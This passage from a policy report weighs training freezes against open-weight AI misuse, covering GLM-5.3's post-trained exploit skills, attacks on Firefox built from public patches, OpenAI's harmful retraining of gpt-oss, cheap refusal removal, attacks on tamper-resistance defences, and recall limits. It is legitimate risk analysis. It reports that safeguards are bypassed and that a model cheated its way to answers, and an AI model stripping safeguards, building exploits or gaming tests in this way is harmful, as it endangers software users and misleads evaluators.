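For misuse, the results on hacking and on private tests are more informative than a general average, and they suggest a lag of four to ten months. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, and Epoch's October estimate for hacking is at least as long as the upper end of AISI's range.

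Although its weights are public, GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a home computer. Smaller models tend to catch up later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 result in which models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less. If that pattern holds, a group with a small cluster would get a frontier skill first, and a person with a gaming computer would get it some months later. The pattern may not hold for hacking, where long tasks seem to favour larger models.

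### How capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), examines the economics behind this catching up. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Both changes make any given capability cheaper, so more people can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same changes let the best-funded developers get more from their money. The leaders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

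Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match it for about $11 million, but a company still spending $100 million could stay ahead with a training run that would have cost $900 million at the old prices.

A follower may need much less training compute than the developer it is catching up to. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148, while OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as much, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

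A freeze would limit the performance effect far more than the access effect. Leaders could no longer use their savings to train larger models, but followers could still use better methods and cheaper chips to match the capabilities the leaders already had.

Followers can also learn from a leader's model through distillation, by training their own models on its answers to a huge number of questions. The weaker model gets worked solutions to problems it might otherwise have had to solve by long trial and error. The developer needs an account, or more often a great many accounts, but not the stronger model's weights. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign companies such as DeepSeek of distillation.

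Training a model on another model's answers can take little money and compute. Willison gives a price of $25 per million output tokens for recent Claude Opus models, so a billion tokens of answers would cost about $25,000. By the formula in the previous section, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on them would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fortieth of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft.

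Distillation has limits, though. Providers can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts behind them. Distillation also copies only what a model reveals in its answers, so strong safeguards make it harder to copy dangerous skills directly. But they do not stop someone from copying general programming skill, which is also useful for hacking.

### The lag under each design of restraint

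The effect of a company pause depends on which companies join. If Anthropic alone stopped, its closed competitors would keep advancing and the lag would change little. If all the leading American companies stopped, open-weight developers abroad could match them in perhaps four to ten months at their recent pace, and then overtake them. American chip controls might not prevent this. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The open-weight developers' progress might slow once they had no stronger model to distil from, but by then the public could download models as capable as those of the companies that had paused.

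The effect of a training cap depends on where it is set. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop runs on the scale of GPT-5 but let DeepSeek train another model with as much compute as V4-Pro. Open-weight developers could keep improving their methods until they caught up with existing closed models, and there would be no newer closed models ahead of them.

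A cap of 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft, would hold back the followers as well. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a run of that size would need about two years of progress to match V4-Pro and nearly four to match GPT-5. Developers could catch up much faster by using post-training and distillation on the open-weight models they already had, and the cap alone would leave both legal. It would also let a company publish the weights of a closed model trained before the cap, which would immediately eliminate the lag for that model's abilities. A company losing customers might have good commercial reasons to do so, and a thief who posted stolen weights would have the same effect.

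Of the three designs, only the extended cap could keep the gap between closed and open-weight models roughly where it was. It would stop new releases and large-scale post-training, so most abilities found only in closed models would remain exclusive to them. Small-scale distillation would still be hard to detect from outside, and while the closed models remained on sale, much would depend on how well their providers watched for it.

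If such an agreement had begun on 12 June 2026, the open-weight models in circulation would not have included GLM-5.2 but would have included DeepSeek V4-Pro, which fell short of Sonnet 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack. Starting it five days later would have let people keep GLM-5.2 too, which got as far as Opus 4.5 in the same attack.

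## GLM-5.3 and the hacking skill gained without a new base model

In mid-August 2026, two months after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced a successor that was much better at hacking. *GLM-5.3*, the model's official description on Hugging Face, says that both models have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training". If a worldwide ban on training new base models had begun the day after GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai could still have made GLM-5.3 lawfully.

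### What Z.ai changed

The table gives Z.ai's scores for the two models as percentages, except on ExploitGym, where the score is the number of tasks solved out of 869, with two hours for each. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE | Carry out software engineering work | 46.2 | 66.9 |
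| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitGym | Build exploits for many kinds of software | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for part of the Chrome browser | 24.4 | 54.4 |

The model improved only modestly at finding flaws, where GLM-5.2 was already strong, but its scores for exploiting them more than doubled.

Z.ai ran all five tests itself and had an interest in high scores, but outsiders got similar results. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench and scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and GLM-5.3 at 52%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. CAISI got about 61% for GLM-5.3, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task. The coding gains also appeared in a test of difficult software projects run by an outside firm, Proximal, where GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2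 fifth, according to KrASIA.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces and is rewarded when it succeeds. The method was much the same as for GLM-5.2, but there were more tasks, and they were more varied and closer to real jobs. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was slow, speed it up and prove that the output was no worse. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the model's attempts.

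Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI, the model's skill at exploiting them also doubled, which the company did not intend. If so, a rule against training models to attack would have been hard to apply here, because the training that improved the model's attacks was largely in programming and finding flaws, skills that defenders also want. Z.ai has not published how much each kind of training contributed.

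Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks. It said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed time to test it and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, selected security firms could use the model in controlled settings. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were released, so the delay gave defenders a short head start at most.

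The released model's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but two independent groups that used the model for attacks met no refusals.

### Tests of complete attacks

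One of those groups was the security firm Irregular, which gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a way in, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the firm's multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's July study, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

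"At least once" is a low standard, which the model could meet without being able to repeat an attack reliably. The best closed models were also well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

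Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized during training. A model that has memorized a program's original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous, so these tests may overstate how well it would find flaws in software it had never seen. The same doubt doesn't apply to the simulated attacks, where the model had to make a series of steps work.

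GLM-5.3 came closer to the frontier in other tests. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic found it developed working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. By this measure, Z.ai had nearly matched by August the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview in April, using a base model it already had.

### Why a published fix reveals a flaw

The clearest evidence that these skills work on real software comes from Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

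To repair a flaw, programmers change the faulty part of the code. An expert who compares the old and new versions can often work out what was wrong. A published repair can therefore lead attackers to the flaw, and it protects only those who have installed it. Security researchers call the time between publication and installation the patch gap.

Firefox is open-source, so repairs appear in its public code before the next version ships. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 identified which changes concerned security. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that detailed bug reports also stay private for several months after a repair ships, largely to protect people who are slow to update. Withholding the reports helps less if a model can work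 out the flaw from the code.

Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public on the day each version of Firefox came out. They allowed it up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. The model produced working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Just opening a malicious web page would have exposed files on the user's computer, possibly including saved passwords.

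Each successful exploit cost about $1,000 in computing once everything was in place. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. Ament and colleagues say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That fairly describes the instructions they gave the model, but it is less accurate about the preparation, which a real beginner would have to repeat, buy or copy from someone else.

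The exploits for the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that was not yet public, which GLM-5.3 found by itself in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks on Firefox harder. They also spent about $100,000 trying to produce similar exploits for Chrome and failed, though they don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models.

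Keeping the source code private gives only partial protection. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model produced eight complete exploits. Epoch has not tried this with open-weight models.

The patch gap is especially relevant to a freeze because new patches would keep giving attackers the information they need. A model trained in 2026 would have no training data on software written in 2030, but its user could give it the latest patch and the surrounding code. It would remain useful to attackers for as long as people were slow to install updates. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but updates for routers and phones often take weeks or months to reach users, and Epoch is particularly worried about those devices. A freeze would at least give manufacturers time to shorten these delays before attackers had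 better models.

### Whether the training would fit under a cap

A limit on post-training might have prevented this gain. MIRI's draft treaty would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Z.ai has not published how much computation it used for GLM-5.3, so the amount can only be roughly estimated.

Reinforcement learning adds about two operations to the six in the earlier rule of thumb, because the model must write its attempts before it can learn from them. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so:

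8 × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

At that rate, a limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow about 310 billion tokens. If each attempt took 75,000 tokens, roughly what the finished model wrote per task in one of Z.ai's own coding tests, the limit would allow about 4.2 million attempts.

| Practice tasks | Attempts at each | Total FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
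| 50,000 | 100 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Banned |

The numbers of tasks and attempts are invented, but both rows are plausible for a company of Z.ai's size. The estimate also leaves out several uses of computation. Models in training have to process the output of the programs they run, which can be much longer than the text they generate. Some attempts are too flawed to train on, and the agents that built and graded the tasks used computation too. On the other hand, many attempts may have been far shorter than 75,000 tokens.

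The draft's limit on post-training is small compared with the base run. Z.ai says in *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report on an earlier model in the series, that the model's base training began with 27 trillion tokens. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is about 1.5% of this, so a company deliberately scaling up its post-training could easily have exceeded it.

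The real run was therefore probably fairly close to the limit and may have exceeded it. Even if it did, Z.ai might have got much of the gain from a smaller run, or split the work into several runs, since each run counts separately under the draft. Nobody outside the company can say how much skill would have been lost. A looser cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with no separate limit for post-training, would almost certainly have made no difference, because under the same assumptions it would allow about 42 million attempts.

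Z.ai needed computation, but it also had to design many realistic tasks and make sure the model could not earn rewards by cheating. A small group that downloaded GLM-5.2 would have struggled to do this by itself, but the work would be much easier if somebody published the tasks.

### Gains that need no training

People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. A model that carries out long tasks runs inside other software, which passes it instructions, lets it use tools and controls which parts of its earlier work it receives.

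Japan's AI Safety Institute found out by accident how much this software matters. In its first test on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers found in the records that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings, including how the software handled the model's earlier reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

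Most of that jump came from correcting a poor set-up, so it mainly shows that a poor test can hide a model's ability, not that better software can make any model fourteen times as good. With the first result alone, the institute could have called GLM-5.3 harmless, yet once the weights were public, anyone who found the right settings would have had the full ability. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute warns against treating a low score under one set of conditions as proof that an open-weight model lacks a skill.

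Good software can also improve a set-up that already works. Mozilla attributes its recent success in finding flaws in Firefox both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering their results. Another technique is to combine models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was a weaker hacker than Z.ai's GLM-5.1 but approached problems differently, so the two together were more capable than either alone.

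Giving a model more time also improves its results. Z.ai ran ExploitGym with limits of two and six hours per task. The longer limit raised the number of tasks GLM-5.3 solved from 105 to 130, and the number GLM-5.2 solved from 29 to 39. GLM-5.2 still solved far fewer tasks with six hours than GLM-5.3 did with two, so on this test tripling the time helped much less than post-training did.

A cap on training restricts none of these methods. Longer runs would also become more affordable during a freeze as chips got cheaper, unless governments also controlled chip sales.

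### Whether a fixed base has a ceiling

Supporters of a cap can reply that such gains must run out. Post-training mostly brings out and improves what a model learned in base training, so more post-training on the same base model should eventually add little. If that point comes soon, a ban on new base models would still limit misuse, though only after a delay.

GLM-5.3 improved far more at doing things than at knowing things. It scored 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, which is almost the same as CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. That test leaves little room for improvement, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports a score of 34% on a broad test of factual knowledge, well below other top models. Skills that depend on rare knowledge may therefore be harder to add without a new base model than hacking, which a model can practise on a computer with immediate feedback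 on whether an attempt worked. However, a model can look up some of the missing information.

Z.ai's measured progress at finding flaws has also slowed. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives CyberGym scores of 43.2% for GLM-5, 68.7% for GLM-5.1, and 77.2% and 84.5% for the next two models. The slowdown may be due to the test having little room left to show improvement, since the best closed models also score about 84%. On ExploitBench, which was much harder for GLM-5.2, the latest round of post-training brought the largest gain.

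Closed models remain clearly better at building exploits. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%, compared with GLM-5.3's 54.4%. The closed models' developers may have better base models, better post-training or both, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to tell which. Post-training the same base model for several more rounds and reporting whether the gains shrank would be more informative than this comparison. Existing models could do part of that post-training; GLM-5.3 scored 39.8% on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve other models.

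Even if there is a limit to the hacking skill a model can gain without a new base model, it was well above GLM-5.2's level. A government that tested open-weight models on the day a freeze began would be measuring a lower bound on what they could later do.

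## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after harmful retraining

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it made dangerous versions of the model by retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company compared these versions, which it kept private, with other models. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often the version they planned to release would refuse harmful requests, which shows little about what other people could turn it into.

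The study explicitly assumed a skilled attacker who had specialist data, good training software and at least $1 million of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which few attackers could have matched at the time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes their results hard to interpret.

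OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and also tried to make it better at biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained it on specialist tasks with a web browser. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It mainly wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in its rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level.

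### What the retraining changed

Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model kept its general ability in science. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After retraining, it scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to answer the questions.

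OpenAI found it harder to add skill to the model. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had created practice material for that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, and the model did about as well as o3 on average.

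The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Its score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, and no model completed an attack without hints.

| | Effect of removing refusals | Effect of training for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large on questions the released model refused | Some improvement, helped by web browsing |
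| Hacking | None, because the model already answered | Slight, within the margin of error |

Most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses: managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Other methods of improving its performance gained at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

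This result has become a poor guide to open-weight models in general. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for building exploits by post-training it on a wide range of realistic tasks. Wallace and colleagues had listed small training sets and simple tools among the reasons they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their hacking result shows that training on a few hundred puzzles does little for a model that is poor at long tasks, but not that a better-designed training run would also fail.

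At the prices used earlier, $1 million would buy about 18 times as much post-training as MIRI's draft treaty allows in a single run. The draft could so stop an attacker from spending all of that money on one run to make a model more skilled, but it could not stop them from removing the model's refusals.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either biology or hacking. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it tested the model much more severely than by checking refusals alone. A low score after one team's best effort does not prove that nobody could get a higher one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in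 February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### What it costs to remove refusals

People without OpenAI's resources can remove refusals too. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for less than $200. Removing refusals gets harder as models get larger, but people have done it to large open-weight models within days of their release, and by July 2026 researchers had shown it could be done on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Casper and colleagues note that some of the thousands of altered models already available have also been trained further for specifically malicious tasks.

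In a pilot benchmark in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests that, if answered, would help someone prepare for terrorism. The testers asked each question once and did not try to get round refusals. Two of the models were altered versions that other people had stripped of their safeguards and posted online, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

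The other models were far from reliable at refusing. Across the whole sample, including the two altered models, 57% of answers were outright refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the reason the user gave for asking. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would have found. Some open-weight models refused as consistently as the best closed ones, so the main difference between the two kinds is what users can do to them after release.

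The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and two altered models are too few to represent thousands. A model that answers harmful requests also may not answer them well. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at other things, and a model that has little knowledge will give bad advice even without refusals. But once the weights are public, refusals offer very little protection against misuse for any harmful task the model can already do well.

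### Whether one more release adds much risk

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to models that were already public. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of its use. On this argument, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models.

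Gpt-oss added little by that measure. The model card reports that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. After retraining, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, and on SecureBio's tests it scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The real gap may have been smaller, because OpenAI did not retrain the other models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

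But each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and that each new release beats the previous best by only 4 points. After ten releases, anyone can download a model that scores 80.

Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error of several points, so measurement error could easily hide a 4-point rise. Competing companies can also cite each other's latest models, and each can then truthfully claim to have changed very little.

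Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did this by testing whether gpt-oss reached the High level, which does not change when a competitor releases a model. A fixed limit would stop the rise in risk if every developer respected it and tested for it in the same way, but so far each company sets its own.

Under a training cap, open-weight developers catching up with older closed models could still argue that each release is only a small step beyond what is already available. If an extended cap allowed releases with permission, regulators would face the same argument in every application.

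### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Some defences are part of the weights, so they remain when somebody downloads the model. The most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone retraining the model then has to teach it the material from the beginning, whereas a little retraining can bring out knowledge that a model still contains but has been trained to withhold.

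In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For others, they removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so about 5% of that stage's data was removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

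O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the ordinary model and about as well on everything else. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing post-training methods.

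That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the data the models were first trained on. The same amount of retraining on a model with 40 billion active parameters would take less than a hundredth of the computation that triggers monitoring under MIRI's draft. A patient attacker could retrain on much more text without being noticed, if they could find enough that was suitable.

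A filtered model can also use dangerous information it never learned if it can find it through a web search or read it in a document somebody provides. Some post-training defences helped against this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining them with filtering. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who combined methods of attack.

It is uncertain how well filtering would work on a frontier model. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each document the filter misses, and so may need stricter filters.

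Filtering the training data had less encouraging results for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data for that model but not for its closed model o4-mini. When it removed the refusals from both models and compared them, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. The most likely explanation is that the remaining half was still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove nearly all of the biological material. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that attackers might not gain much by adding biological data, since having less of it made so little difference.

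Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to prevent simple behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They leave open whether it can work for skills closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to computer security.

### Training a model to resist tampering

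Developers can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In one method, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful retraining during the model's original training, and adjusts the weights until the model still refuses after it. Another method ties harmful and harmless abilities together, so that retraining the model for harm also makes it less useful in general.

O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred steps of retraining, and often far fewer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that attackers don't even need to retrain the model. Simple attacks without retraining on two leading defences raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

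Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. That would still be useful, because far fewer people could remove a model's safeguards if it cost $1 million instead of $200. But the benefit would last only until one of them posted the modified model.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering training data to limit the hacking ability of one of the most capable open-weight models, though nobody knew whether filtering would work for hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and the company promises to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach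 it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

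| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, a kind of comparison that few developers have published. But the extra post-training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Much of the skill evidently came from general programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. The cuts also could not erase anything that Kimi K3 had already learned.

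All four scores come from Moonshot's own test. Government testers have examined the earlier model, Kimi K3, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits. These results help show how capable Kimi K3 is, but not whether the cuts to its successor, K3.1 Pro, worked. A better test would be to retrain K3.1 Pro on the missing material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how quickly the skill returned.

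Moonshot justified the release with a version of the marginal-risk argument. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open weights help organisations check their own software, particularly old programs that nobody else reviews.

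Although it is called "absolute", this standard loosens as other models improve. It lets an open-weight model become as dangerous as the best closed models after a short delay. A training cap would stop the frontier from advancing, but after three months every closed model on public sale would be old enough to serve as the comparison. A developer following Moonshot's rule could then publish weights almost as good at hacking as the best of those models. The table also shows the baseline rising in practice. K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than Kimi K3, but Moonshot can reasonably say that it has added little because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scores higher still.

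### Copies already in circulation

Filtering and tamper resistance can protect only models that developers have not yet released. People who already have gpt-oss can ignore a safer successor, and anyone planning an attack has good reason to. Moonshot's cuts likewise don't change Kimi K3 or any model from companies that made no cuts.

A freeze would make filtering harder to use. Filtering works best from the start of base training, but training gpt-oss took about five times as much computation as MIRI's draft would allow for a new model, so developers could not rebuild it without the dangerous material. They could still filter smaller models. They could also add tamper resistance to a closed model before publishing its weights, if the extra training stayed within the limits. Without a freeze, a filtered model could eventually surpass the unfiltered ones in general ability, and an attacker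 would have to choose between the more capable model and one without its safeguards. Attackers would not face that choice at first under the draft.

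## The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the limits of recall

Governments that froze AI development could also try to remove models that people had already downloaded. The nearest thing to a test is the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022 that makes images from written descriptions. Its developer deleted the main public copy in August 2024, but two years later anyone could still download the model.

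### Who withdrew the model and why

The AI company Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from another, Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway trained it on images from LAION, a huge public index of web images. In December 2023, David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that the index included child sexual abuse images.

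LAION released a cleaned-up version of its dataset in August 2024, but this did not change the models already trained on the original. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images.

Stanford had named Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway removed it from Hugging Face the same week, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it no longer actively maintained, but the timing suggests that the criticism may have played a part.

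This was a mild form of recall. Runway deleted its own copy, but nobody forced other websites or cloud companies to delete theirs. A government that could punish them would probably get more copies removed.

### What remained

By 7 September 2024, little more than a week after the withdrawal, volunteers had put a copy of the model on Hugging Face. When aki0327, a user of the site's forum, could not open Runway's old page, another user recommended the volunteers' copy, saying it had "the same content".

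Hugging Face's download counter, which covers roughly the latest month, showed 3.77 million downloads of that copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Downloads had fallen by more than a third but were still not far below those of gpt-oss-120b, a model three years newer. Many downloads come from automated software, so there were far fewer users than downloads, and most users presumably had lawful purposes. Still, deleting the original page had hardly made the model harder to find.

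At least one cloud company was also still offering to run the model for customers in September 2025, as DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* shows.

A larger removal also failed to take models out of circulation. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. People had been using the site's models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Users organised to save the files in the short time before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face.

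Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. The finding covers open models as a group, so it does not show how much Stable Diffusion 1.5 contributed or whether its withdrawal reduced the harm. But it means one serious form of misuse already relies mainly on models that a freeze would leave in use.

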